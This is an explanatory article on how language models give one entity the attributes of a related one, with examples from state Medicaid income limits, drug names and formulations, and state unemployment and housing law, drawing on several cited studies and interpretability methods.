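# How language models give one entity the attributes of a related entity

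## What does it mean for a model to give one thing another thing's attributes?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes answer a question about one thing with a fact about a closely related one. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked two commercial models, one state at a time, for the income limits of Medicaid and CHIP, the US public health insurance programmes for people on low incomes and for children. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 405% of the federal poverty line as the highest family income at which a baby under one qualifies in New Mexico. The correct limit is 305%. New York's limit is 405%, according to *Medicaid and CHIP Income Eligibility Limits for Children*, a table from the health-policy research organisation KFF.

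New Mexico's income limit for a family of three is about $81,300 a year, but the model's answer puts it at about $107,900. A couple with a new baby and an income of $95,000 would expect coverage that the state does not offer them if they relied on it. Both limits are based on the 2025 poverty line, which *Medicaid and CHIP Income Eligibility Levels* (2026), from MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on both programmes, puts at $15,650 for one person plus $5,500 for each further family member, or $26,650 for a family of three.

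### Siblings and the attributes that separate them

An entity is a particular thing or kind of thing that has attributes, such as a drug, one version of a camera, or New Mexico's Medicaid programme. Sibling entities belong to the same immediate category and share most, but not all, of their attributes. For example, the Medicaid programmes of the 50 states and the District of Columbia are siblings. They all count most applicants' income by the same federal rules, so the counting method is a shared attribute. Income limits vary among them, so the income limit is a distinguishing attribute.

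An attribute can reveal that a model has confused two entities only if its value differs between them. New Mexico and Oregon both have a limit of 305% for infants, so a model that answered the New Mexico question with Oregon's figure would be right, and nobody could tell from the answer where the figure came from.

Online retailers have a formal version of the same idea. *Positional task conditioning for scalable defect detection across product families* (2026) defines a product family *F* as a set of products, each a list of attribute-value pairs. The family's "variating attributes" *V(F)* are the attributes that take more than one value across its products. For a T-shirt sold in several sizes and colours, *V(F)* = {size, colour}.

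Property induction means inferring that a property known of one thing or category also holds for another. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard example in which people who hear that robins have sesamoid bones (small bones inside tendons) expect sparrows to have them too, but are much less sure about whales. Property inheritance is the special case in which a property passes from a category to its members through a taxonomic ("is a kind of") relation. For example, birds have feathers and a robin is a kind of bird, so robins have feathers.

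A wrong transfer, also known as harmful overgeneralisation, is an answer that gives one entity a related entity's attribute where the two differ.

### Why copying from a sibling usually works

Property induction is mostly useful. Sobotka and colleagues point out that people infer many of an object's properties from its category instead of storing them all separately. This lets them predict things about an object they have barely encountered. A language model is in a similar position when its training text hardly mentions a new product but mentions the product's predecessor very often.

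Suppose two versions of a camera have the same values for 18 of 20 attributes and differ only in battery life and maximum video length. A model has good information about the old version and none about the new one, so it answers every question about the new version with the old version's value. With one question per attribute, it scores 90% overall but 0% on battery life and maximum video length, because the old values are correct only where the two versions agree.

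The 90% figure also depends on people asking about all 20 attributes equally often. But buyers choosing between the two cameras ask about battery life and video length, because those are the attributes that differ. If a share *q* of all questions concerns distinguishing attributes, copying gives the right answer to a share 1 − *q*, which is 90% when *q* is a tenth, 50% when it is a half and zero when buyers ask only about the differences. A model could therefore score well on a benchmark that samples attributes evenly without helping buyers choose between the cameras.

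Without other information, the old version's value is the best guess for an attribute picked at random. The model has not learned which attributes tend to change between versions.

### Other ways of being wrong

Researchers file most false statements by language models under "hallucination", and several kinds look the same to a reader.

Some wrong answers are invented rather than taken from a related entity. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an open model was asked for one person's birthday three times and gave three different wrong dates, with no sign that any of them belonged to a relative or colleague. *HAD* (2025), a classification built for detecting hallucinations, separates statements that contradict established knowledge from statements with no basis in the world. It puts confusion between individuals or time periods in the first group, where wrongly transferred attributes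 also fit.

Other answers are out of date. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, traces them to a model's stored knowledge staying fixed after training. Unlike a wrong transfer, an outdated answer gives an entity its own old value rather than another entity's value. Sometimes the two errors can't be told apart. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 41% as Oklahoma's limit for parents, and Feng found that 41% is both Iowa's current figure and Oklahoma's figure from 2018. Product versions make the distinction even less clear. If people still own and ask about the old camera, its battery life is a sibling's attribute, whereas last year's price for the same camera is just out of date.

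Some questions don't specify which entity they are about. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on questions with the referent missing. The models asked for clarification in about a third of cases and otherwise guessed, with lower accuracy and no more doubt in their wording. If somebody asks for "the infant limit" without naming a state and gets New York's, the guess may be a bad one, but the model hasn't given New York's limit to another named state.

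None of this shows whether the model lacked the right value or had it and failed to use it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a simple check: ask the same question in about ten different wordings. If any wording brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If none does, and the model never admits doubt, they call it a "confabulation". Extra wordings can only move a question from confabulation to illusion, so the count of confabulations is an upper bound on the number of answers the model cannot produce under any wording. Wrong transfers could be either kind. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, had models choose between two similar scientists based on one decisive fact. Many wrong choices came from models that gave the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately.

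### Counting matches with the sibling

A single wrong answer that matches the sibling's value is weak evidence, so the test needs many questions on which the two siblings differ. Researchers keep only the wrong answers, count how many match the sibling's value, and compare that count with the number expected by chance. The earlier paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also looks only at errors. It measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, so that two models don't look alike just because both are accurate.

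Suppose each question has ten possible values, one right and nine wrong, and the sibling's value is one of the nine. If a model gives 30 wrong answers and the nine wrong values are equally likely, about 30 ÷ 9 ≈ 3 answers should match the sibling by chance, give or take two. If 24 match, luck is a very unlikely explanation, because the probability of 24 or more chance matches is about four in a billion billion. To estimate roughly how large the effect is, let *t* be the share of wrong answers that come from the sibling, and let the rest fall at random among the nine wrong values. Then *t* + (1 − *t*)/9 = 24/30, so *t* is about 0.78. About 23 of the 30 errors are therefore transfers, and the other seven are ordinary mistakes, about one of which matches the sibling's value by chance.

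The assumption that all wrong answers are equally likely is weak. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some wrong answers are attractive in themselves, and if one of them happens to be the sibling's value, many answers will match it without any transfer. It would be better to measure the baseline, for instance by counting how often wrong answers about an unrelated entity give that same value. If that rate were 40%, chance would produce about 12 matches in 30 wrong answers, and 24 would still stand out. If it were 75%, chance would produce 22 or 23, and 24 matches would no longer be evidence of transfer.

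Real data are also harder to interpret because an entity may have many related entities. The 51 programmes in Feng's study share only 30 to 36 distinct values for each quantity, so a wrong number often equals some other state's by coincidence. Feng therefore counts a wrong answer as another state's only if the model repeats it in a second independent run and it isn't the asked state's own limit under a different reporting convention, one of that state's values from 2018 to 2024, or a standard federal figure. Counting every match with another state gives 37 cases for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 47 for GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 153 questions each. The stricter procedure leaves 10 and 25.

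The model's 405% limit for New Mexico is one of the easier errors to trace, because New York is the only state with that limit. But as Feng says, such a match is consistent with the model having retrieved the other state's fact and does not prove it. Better evidence has to come from examining the model's internal computations.

### What researchers can see inside a model

Developers train a language model on a very large amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Whatever the model learns about categories, including which things are siblings, comes from the text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's support documents.

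A language model turns each token in a prompt into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds to each list, partly using the lists of earlier tokens, and the model computes its prediction from the final layer. The list for a piece of text at a given layer is called its representation, or activation.

Cosine similarity measures how close two representations are in direction. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) gives the usual formula, (**h**₁ · **h**₂) / (|**h**₁| |**h**₂|), which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, as unrelated ones ideally would be. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Sobotka and colleagues found that entities with a closer common category come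 to have more similar representations, so the measure matters for siblings. But even a score of 0.96 can mean very little, because in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), random pairs averaged between 0.86 and 0.99 at certain layers, depending on the model. A high score for two drug names is informative only when compared with the score for two arbitrary words at the same layer.

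A probe is a classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's representations, such as which state a sentence is about. If the probe succeeds, the information is probably there. But in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the model may not use it, since later layers may ignore it. They also warn that a complicated enough probe can score well on noise, so they recommend using simple probes and comparing the results with those of a second probe trained on random labels.

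Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain it in *PatchLens* with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers save the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then run the Colosseum prompt again with the activation at one layer and one token replaced by the saved one. If the output shifts to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two monuments. If it stays "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. The same procedure works, at least in principle, with New York and New Mexico.

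### When a transfer does harm

Many wrong transfers are harmless, such as the wrong colour for a T-shirt that the buyer can see in the photograph. But a dose that is right for one formulation of a drug can be an overdose in another, and a family that trusts the wrong income limit may turn down other insurance.

Kim and colleagues use the word "hallucination" only for confident errors, because "I'm not sure, but maybe 405%" prompts a reader to check the figure in a way that a flat "405%" does not.

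The last condition is that the reader cannot see the error, and wrong transfers are probably harder to spot than inventions. An invented limit of 4,000% looks absurd. A limit of 405% for New Mexico looks plausible because it is the real limit for children in New York's CHIP, and a reader who searches for the number will find it in KFF's table. To catch the mistake, the reader has to check New Mexico's row.

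## Do models confuse related drugs and their formulations?

Drug names often show which drugs are related. The World Health Organization oversees a naming system in which many endings stand for a class of drugs. Names ending in -cillin, for example, belong to relatives of penicillin, and names ending in -pril belong to ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure. Someone who has never heard of a particular -pril can make a good guess at what it treats. A language model can too, and its answer may look the same whether it comes from facts about the drug or from the name's ending.

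### Invented drugs with real endings

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, separated these two possibilities by inventing drugs. They used 653 drugs from an American Medical Association list that gives an example drug and a class definition for each of several hundred name parts. For each drug, they kept the ending of the name and invented the rest (the stem), so that ampicillin became dimicillin. They also made a control name with two nonsense halves, such as dimiglimto. Google searches found no medicine with any of the invented drug names. A model that knew only facts about individual drugs could infer no more about dimicillin than about dimiglimto.

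The study tested ten models. Three were commercial (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini), one was Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the other six had 4 to 7 billion parameters. Three of those six, MedGemma, HuatuoGPT and Meditron3, had extra training on medicine.

In the multiple-choice test, the question was "What is dimicillin?" and the options were the definition of the drug class that the name's ending implies, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and the correct answer, "non-existent drug". In the open-ended test, the model had to say whether dimicillin was effective and appropriate for treating some condition. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the reply treated dimicillin as a real medicine. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 92.3% of a sample of 300 replies.

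Giving an invented drug name a real ending made models more likely to choose the class definition and to discuss the drug as if it existed. In the multiple-choice test, the effect was stronger in the larger models than in the 7-billion-parameter ones, so scale doesn't seem to remove this weakness. The open-ended results are harder to interpret for Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT because they often accepted pure nonsense names too. Adding the endings to ordinary words also misled models, and some described "tablecillin" as a medicine. Asking models to reason before answering made them reject more invented drugs, but also slightly more real ones.

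Not every ending has this effect. Mo and colleagues attached each ending to ten invented stems and tested the resulting names on two of the small models, Qwen2.5 and Ai2's OLMo 3. They report the results somewhat inconsistently, writing in the main text that few endings worked reliably across stems but in an appendix that reliable endings were widespread. Both sections list cancer-drug classes, such as PARP and EGFR inhibitors, as the strongest cases.

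### How much of a real name a model uses

Real drugs are a harder case because a model may know the drug, the ending of its name, or both. Mo and colleagues therefore swapped the two halves of each real name independently, which gives four versions. The probabilities in this table are made up to show the calculation.

| Version | Example | Probability of the correct definition |
|---|---|---|
| Real stem, real ending (RR) | ampicillin | 0.90 |
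| Invented stem, real ending (NR) | dimicillin | 0.70 |
| Real stem, invented ending (RN) | ampiglimto | 0.15 |
| Invented stem, invented ending (NN) | dimiglimto | 0.10 |

The score for the ending is

AffixScore = (p_NR − p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN),

averaged over ten sets of invented names. Here it is (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75, so the ending alone supplies three quarters of what the model gains from seeing the real name. A matching score for the stem is (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.80, or about 0.06. The remainder, about 0.19, is what Mo and colleagues call the holistic score. It measures what the model gets only from the two real halves together, and they treat it as a sign of knowledge about that particular drug. The three scores always add up to 1.

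They then recorded "no signal" for any drug whose real name didn't reliably raise the probability by more than 0.1 over pure nonsense. They classified each remaining drug by its highest score if that score led by at least 0.1, and otherwise called it mixed. In the open-ended test, they used the probability that the model would answer "Yes" instead of the probability of a definition.

| Model and test | Mainly the ending | Mainly the whole name | No signal | Stem or mixed |
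|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 384 | 34 |
| OLMo 3, open-ended | 80 | 172 | 334 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5, multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 250 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5, open-ended | 110 | 187 | 258 | 98 |
| Meditron3, multiple choice | 204 | 152 | 242 | 55 |
| Meditron3, open-ended | 39 | 97 | 474 | 43 |

Models recognised between 6% and 32% of the 653 drugs mainly by the ending of the name, depending on the model and the test. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026) gives a range of 12% to 18% for OLMo, the institute's own model. The "no signal" group is the largest in every row, but it isn't evidence of transfer, because the models don't seem to recognise many of these drugs' names. Meditron's 474 instead comes from answering yes to nearly everything.

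You can't tell from a model's accuracy which drugs it recognises by the ending of the name. In the multiple-choice test, Qwen picked the right definition for 80.1% of the drugs it recognised by the ending and 78.8% of those it recognised by the whole name. This makes sense because the wrong options came from unrelated drugs, so the ending was enough to rule them out. The question was about an attribute that related drugs share, so copying the answer from a related drug gave the right result.

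The models' explanations rarely reveal this reliance on endings either. Mo and colleagues asked three models to explain their choices for 70 ending-driven drugs. OLMo chose the right definition for 56 and mentioned the ending in 3 of those explanations. Qwen was right on 51 and mentioned it in 3, and Meditron was right on 65 and mentioned it in 1. When the researchers replaced the stems with invented ones, so that the ending was the only useful clue, Meditron chose the class definition for 42 of the 70 and cited the ending twice.

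A drug's rarity was at most weakly related to how much models relied on the ending of its name. Mo and colleagues counted how often each name appears in OLMo's training text, which is public. In the multiple-choice test, rarer drugs had higher ending scores, but the rank correlation was only −0.21. In the open-ended test, they found no significant relationship between rarity and ending score.

### Facts that pass between real drugs

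None of this is a wrong transfer, in which a model gives a real drug another drug's attribute. Mo and colleagues report such cases but not how often they occur. They describe four drugs in detail, all with answers from OLMo.

Antazoline is an antihistamine. Asked whether it works for allergic conjunctivitis, an inflammation of the eye, the model described it as a drug that narrows blood vessels, as naphazoline does. It also warned people with high blood pressure against using it. Antazoline's ending score was 2.27, and a score above 1 means that the model answered "Yes" more strongly for invented names ending in -azoline than for the real name. The ending may not be the only cause, because manufacturers also combine antazoline and naphazoline in the same eye drops, so the two names may have appeared together in the model's training data.

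The other bad case was seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug with an ending score of 1.43. The model credited it with the targets and clinical trials of better-known -ciclib drugs, including a set of breast cancer trials. Its answers about minocycline and zolpidem, which had low ending scores and high holistic ones, contained no borrowed facts. This fits the idea that ending-driven drugs are more vulnerable to the error, but a test of four hand-picked drugs on one small model can't show how often it happens.

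In 78.56% of 70 replies in which models had accepted an invented drug as real, annotators could trace at least some of the claims to real drugs. They could trace every claim in 31% of the replies and some of the claims in another 47%, often because the model had treated the invented name as another name for an existing medicine. The rate is probably far lower for well-known drugs, since a model may have learned facts about them that compete with facts about related drugs, so the 78.56% figure could mislead if applied to real drugs in general. For very obscure drugs, the rate may not be far lower.

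Most replies that accepted an invented drug name with a real ending gave readers no warning. Gemini 3 expressed some doubt in 1.8% of these replies, OLMo in 27.1% and Meditron in 33.6%.

A language model reviewing real patient records probably gave low-dose atorvastatin a warning that applies to simvastatin, a related drug. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b review the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England without any reference works. An experienced clinician then assessed its advice. In one case the model warned of muscle damage because a patient was taking low-dose atorvastatin with amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug. That interaction matters with simvastatin, or with high doses of atorvastatin. However, Normand and colleagues classify the error as applying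 a safety threshold too rigidly, and nobody examined what caused it.

### Where the ending takes effect

Mo and colleagues applied activation patching to find where models use the ending. They ran OLMo and Qwen on names such as dimicillin, saved the activations, and inserted them one at a time into a run on the matching nonsense name. They did this for 168 sets of names covering 56 endings.

Inserting activations had the most effect at the last token of the drug name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the whole prompt in later layers. In both places, it raised the probability of the answer that fits the ending. Activations from names with a real stem and an invented ending had much weaker effects. Mo and colleagues infer that the model first builds the ending into its representation of the drug name and later carries the result to the position where it produces the answer.

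The patching also supports the researchers' sorting of drugs into ending-driven and whole-name groups. For ending-driven drugs, activations from the real name had about the same effect in the early and middle layers as activations from an invented name with the same ending. For whole-name drugs, the real name had a clearly larger effect. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend only on comparing output probabilities, although the researchers chose names for which the real version already made a measurable difference.

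They also trained an intervention on OLMo to find a single direction in its activations that controls the behaviour. At layer 8, pushing the activation one way along that direction changed OLMo's answer to "non-existent" for 84% of the invented drugs it had strongly accepted. Pushing the other way changed its answer to the class definition for 76% of those it had strongly rejected. A random direction had almost no effect. So researchers can increase or decrease OLMo's reliance on the ending of a drug's name, at least for invented names. Nobody has shown that decreasing it would stop OLMo from describing antazoline as naphazoline.

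In released versions of OLMo from different stages of training, the association between name endings and drug classes appeared earlier than drug-specific knowledge. A plausible reason is that the model can learn about the -cillin ending from every drug name that contains it, but can learn facts specific to ampicillin only from text about ampicillin.

### What an ending leaves out

The ending of a drug's name is a good guide to its class because the naming system is designed to show class through endings. The ending marks what the drugs in a class have in common, such as the enzyme they block or the kind of molecule they are, and a model can often infer from that what they treat. *AI-Powered Drug Classification and Indication Mapping for Pharmacoepidemiologic Studies* reports a 2024 test of this kind of task, in which GPT-4o classified 200 prescription entries and reviewers graded 92.5% of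 the outputs as correct or nearly so.

Dose, however, varies within a class because drugs differ in how strongly they act and how much of them reaches the blood. In the NHS study, a 95-year-old man's usual quinapril was out of stock, so his prescriber used ramipril instead. His quinapril dose was 5 mg a day and his ramipril dose was 1.25 mg, a fourfold difference that the shared ending -pril doesn't indicate.

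How quickly a drug is released depends on how the manufacturer makes the tablet or capsule, not on the molecule, so quick-release and slow-release versions share the entire generic name rather than just the ending. Another NHS patient had two prescriptions for the antidepressant venlafaxine, one for 150 mg twice a day and one for 225 mg once a day of Vensir XL, a slow-release brand. You can't tell from the generic name which schedule goes with which product.

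Some contraindications, the conditions in which a patient must not take a drug, apply to a whole class of drugs, so the ending of a drug's name helps a model predict them. But others depend on how the body breaks down one particular drug, or on an effect that other drugs in its class lack.

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) found in *LABEL* that models also seem to learn much less about contraindications than about uses. They took three approved uses and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs and searched for them in Wikipedia and in abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. Together these sources contained 29% of the uses and 16% of the contraindications. Official US drug labels included about equal shares of both (24% and 23%), so contraindications aren't too obscure to be written down.

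The same study shows why knowing a drug's class helps more with its uses than with its contraindications. Counting mentions of a broader disease family as well, such as "diabetes" for type 1 diabetes, raised Wikipedia's coverage of uses by 14 percentage points but its coverage of contraindications by only 1.7. General prose tends to describe what a drug treats in broad terms, but it rarely describes even broadly who should avoid it.

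Model accuracy followed the same pattern. Rayeed and colleagues asked five-option questions of Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on uses rose from 31.5% to 49.8%, while accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27%, where guessing would score 20%. Rayeed and colleagues can't show that thin coverage caused the low scores, because Qwen's developers haven't released the training text. It's also unclear from the questions whether the wrong answers were true of related drugs. Still, a model that has never read a drug's contraindications has little information to keep it from giving those of a related drug.

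### Names that mislead about ingredients

Some medicines have misleading names. New Snow Tablets, for example, contain no snow. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked models for the ingredients of 220 traditional Chinese medicines from China's official pharmacopoeia. All the models got most of the recipes wrong, and one common mistake was to treat the name as a list of ingredients. For Saiga Horn Capsules, which have ten ingredients, a model trained on Chinese medicine listed only saiga horn.

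The other common mistake, which is closer to wrong transfer, was to fill the gaps with herbs that appear in many recipes. Licorice is in 55 of the 220 medicines, but the same specialised model put it in 153. This would be expected if the model had learned what a typical Chinese medicine contains but not what each one contains. The mistake also makes transfer between particular medicines hard to detect, because an answer that includes licorice matches dozens of other medicines.

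Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all well behind current ones, so the size of these errors is weak evidence about today's chatbots. Their yes-or-no test is even weaker evidence, because four of the eight models agreed with every ingredient list, including the 110 that the researchers had altered.

Western brand names cause a related problem because companies choose them for marketing and need not include the standard ending. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gallifant and colleagues, *Language Models Are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, as evidence that models handle generic names well but are less reliable with the brand names that patients know.

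In one example from the NHS review, the model misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate, in three patients' records. It took the drug for a product containing clopidogrel (which prevents blood clots) in one record, a calcium channel blocker in another, and an opioid in the third. If the model had confused Monomil with one particular related drug, the three answers should have agreed. They look more like separate guesses about an unfamiliar name.

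Zapain is a better candidate for a wrong transfer. It combines codeine with paracetamol, but the model gave its ingredients as tramadol and acetaminophen, the American name for paracetamol. The model got the paracetamol right but replaced one opioid with another. Pharmacies also stock a combination of tramadol and paracetamol, a closely related product whose ingredients the model may have attributed to Zapain.

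Of the 178 failures that Normand and colleagues counted, five were errors about what a medicine contains. Most of the others were failures of judgement, such as acting on incomplete information or applying a guideline that didn't suit the patient. The researchers had picked many of the patients for known prescribing risks, and the clinician could see the model's answers while marking. Five in 178 is therefore only a rough guide to how often a model misidentifies a product in this sort of work.

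### Different forms of the same drug

The clearest formulation errors also come from the NHS review, in two cases where the model attributed a tablet's risks to a gel. A woman with a previous blood clot in the lung was using an oestrogen gel for menopausal symptoms, and the model warned that the gel might raise her risk of another clot. The clinician noted that oestrogen absorbed through the skin is not associated with that risk. It is a known risk of oestrogen tablets. In the other case, the model recommended that an 82-year-old with kidney disease immediately stop using an ibuprofen gel, although the skin absorbs far too little ibuprofen to cause the harm that tablets can.

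Strengths of the same product can differ in ways that are easy to get wrong. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, built DoseBench, a set of 230 questions about whether an adult may take more paracetamol or ibuprofen. They took the rules from US product labels:

| Product | Single dose | Wait | Limit in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol Regular Strength (325 mg) | 2 tablets | 4 to 6 hours | 10 tablets (3,250 mg) |
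| Tylenol Extra Strength (500 mg) | 2 caplets | 6 hours | 6 caplets (3,000 mg) |

If a model applies the Regular Strength rules to Extra Strength, someone who took two caplets at 8 a.m. could read that the next dose is fine at noon, two hours too early. If the model also carries over the ten-tablet limit, the daily maximum becomes 5,000 mg instead of the label's 3,000 mg.

Eight models answered between 44.8% and 62.2% of the questions correctly, and they approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the rules prohibit. Kousar and colleagues don't record how many of the errors came from using the wrong product's rule. A false approval can also come from bad arithmetic or from overlooking an earlier dose. In the example they highlight, GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg twice a day because the total stayed within a general daily maximum of 4,000 mg. It ignored the limit on a single dose, and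 the error didn't involve a related product.

There is some evidence that models handle formulations well. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* compares five models on questions from a Chinese competition for pharmacists, and all five did well at spotting an unsuitable dosage form or route of administration. But these were standardised questions that asked for errors, and a model that can spot a wrong form when asked to may still give a patient the dose for a different form. In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on matching drugs to their formulations. That test is closer to the question, but a model could know which forms a drug comes in and still mix up their attributes.

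The evidence on formulations is therefore limited. The NHS cases show that a model can treat a gel as a tablet, but not how often. None of these studies tests whether a model gives the immediate-release dose when asked about an extended-release tablet, and none compares different salts of one drug. Published tests of release forms and insulin strengths are hard to find. Insulin strengths would be important to test because the most concentrated insulin in common use contains five times as much per millilitre as the standard kind.

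## Do models confuse product versions and legal jurisdictions?

Models are easier to test on state laws than on drug formulations, because researchers can ask the same question about every state and look up the correct answers. Software is also easy to test, because researchers can check whether a program works with a given version of a library.

### Why state laws are siblings

A jurisdiction is a territory with its own body of law, such as Alaska or Germany. US state laws on unemployment insurance, which pays people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own, are similar by design. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, explain that the states run the scheme jointly with the federal government, so every state has to settle the same basic issues. Many provisions also follow the wording of the Federal Unemployment Tax Act. But states can depart from the federal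 model, and lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months compiling the differences into a 200-page report.

Alabama and Alaska are a typical pair. The table combines Hariri and Ho's data with findings from a follow-up study, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026).

| Question | Alabama | Alaska | Can the answer be carried over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the scheme cover a charity with four workers for 20 weeks a year? | Yes | Yes | Yes, because federal law requires it |
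| Who counts as an employer? | Anyone with a worker in 20 different weeks, or a $1,500 payroll | Anyone with a worker at any time | No |
| Can the state recover overpaid food benefits from unemployment pay? | Yes | No | No |

A firm that pays one person $1,000 for five weeks' work is an employer in Alaska but not in Alabama. Someone who knew only Alabama's law could not tell which of the three answers also hold in Alaska.

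### Wrong numbers that belong to other states

The most direct test is Feng's study of Medicaid income limits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 48% to 68% of the questions about pregnant women and infants correctly, but only 21% to 28% of those about parents. Feng then sorted the errors that each model repeated in a second run.

| What the repeated wrong answer matches | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
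|---|---|---|
| The same state's figure from an earlier year | 22 | 16 |
| A standard federal figure (100%, 133% or 138%) | 8 | 6 |
| Another state's current figure | 10 | 25 |
| None of these | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 51 | 62 |

Another state's figure accounts for 40% of GPT's repeated errors and 20% of Claude's, though some of the matches are probably coincidences.

Claude's most common error was giving an outdated figure for the correct state. Most of these errors concerned income limits for parents, which many states set in dollars. The same dollar amount is a different percentage of the poverty line each year, so a model that learned the 2022 percentage is wrong by 2025 even if the state hasn't changed its limit.

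No single state appears to be the main source of the traceable errors. GPT gave New York's limit for infants as New Mexico's, and it gave Louisiana a limit for pregnant women that matches Maryland's under a slightly different reporting convention. Claude gave Indiana a limit of 218%, which is Kentucky's limit and also New York's under the other convention. New York is a large state, but Kentucky has fewer people than Indiana, so these examples don't simply show large states' limits replacing those of smaller states.

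Feng also tested whether a model that gives a state's limit correctly tends to give the same limit for other states, using the 35 cases in which a state's limit is unique. Neither model did so significantly more than expected (p = 0.41 and 0.66). With so few cases, the test could easily have missed a real effect, but the result leaves open the possibility that some of the matches are plausible guesses that happen to be correct for another state.

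### What yes-or-no questions can't reveal

Most legal benchmarks can't show whether a wrong answer came from another jurisdiction's law, because a wrong "yes" for Alaska matches every state where "yes" is correct. Hariri and Ho turned the Labor Department's tables into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a state defines "employer" differently from federal law. Without access to the statutes, three models from 2024 averaged 53.6% accuracy, little better than guessing.

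Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly answered only 11% of the questions whose answer was "yes", while GPT-4o mini correctly answered 76% of them, yet their overall accuracy was similar (56% and 51%). Gemini seems to have leaned towards "no" and GPT-4o mini towards "yes", whichever state the question named. Their errors therefore look more like a general bias towards one answer than the use of another state's rules.

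Small models also struggle to tell US states apart on housing law. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, used questions from *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025), which covers more than 50 US jurisdictions. For each question, they measured how often a model gives a higher probability of "yes" for a state where the answer is yes than for one where it is no. Guessing would score 0.5. Before any further training, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.54 to 0.56 and Llama 3.1-8B scored 0.51 to 0.56.

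The researchers deliberately picked facts about which Qwen had no confident belief, which partly explains its low score. Llama's score is more informative, though questions that are hard for one small model are probably hard for another. Neither score is evidence that the models attribute one state's laws to another. A model that gives nearly the same answer for every state may have only a general idea of landlord law.

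In one of Hariri and Ho's examples, Gemini made the opposite mistake, treating a rule that two laws share as if it differed between them. Colorado's law and the federal act both say, in almost identical words, that someone counts as an employer if they have a worker on 20 days, each in a different week. Gemini gave Colorado's threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks.

Overall error rates for legal questions don't show how often models confuse jurisdictions. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported in 2024 that leading models hallucinated on 69% to 88% of specific legal queries. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) found rates of 17% to 33% for commercial research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. Its test included questions on which regional federal appeals courts disagree, but the totals also cover invented citations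 and misread cases. *Place Matters* (2025) compares answers about Los Angeles, London and Sydney. This comparison can show that models know one city's law better than another's, but not where the wrong answers came from.

Questions that involve several jurisdictions are harder for models, but not necessarily because models confuse the jurisdictions. In a legal research test by the evaluation company Vals AI (2025), scores averaged 14 points lower on such questions. When one question asked for a survey of all 50 states, one AI tool ran out of time and another summarised a secondary source. Neither failure involved applying one state's rule to another.

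### Majority rules and minority rules

When states disagree on a legal question, lawyers call the answer most states have adopted the majority rule and a less common answer a minority rule. In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, Doyle and Tucker compared how well models apply majority rules, minority rules and invented rules that no state has adopted. They wrote 8 to 12 short sets of facts for each of three areas: damages, hearsay evidence and noncompete agreements (contracts that stop people from working for a competitor). In each set, the outcome depends on the rule.

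Models did best on majority rules, followed by invented rules, and worst on minority rules. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, they should have done worst on the invented rules, which no state uses. Minority rules are real, so models have probably read about them alongside the more common rules that contradict them. Doyle and Tucker suggest that the common rules interfere with the uncommon ones.

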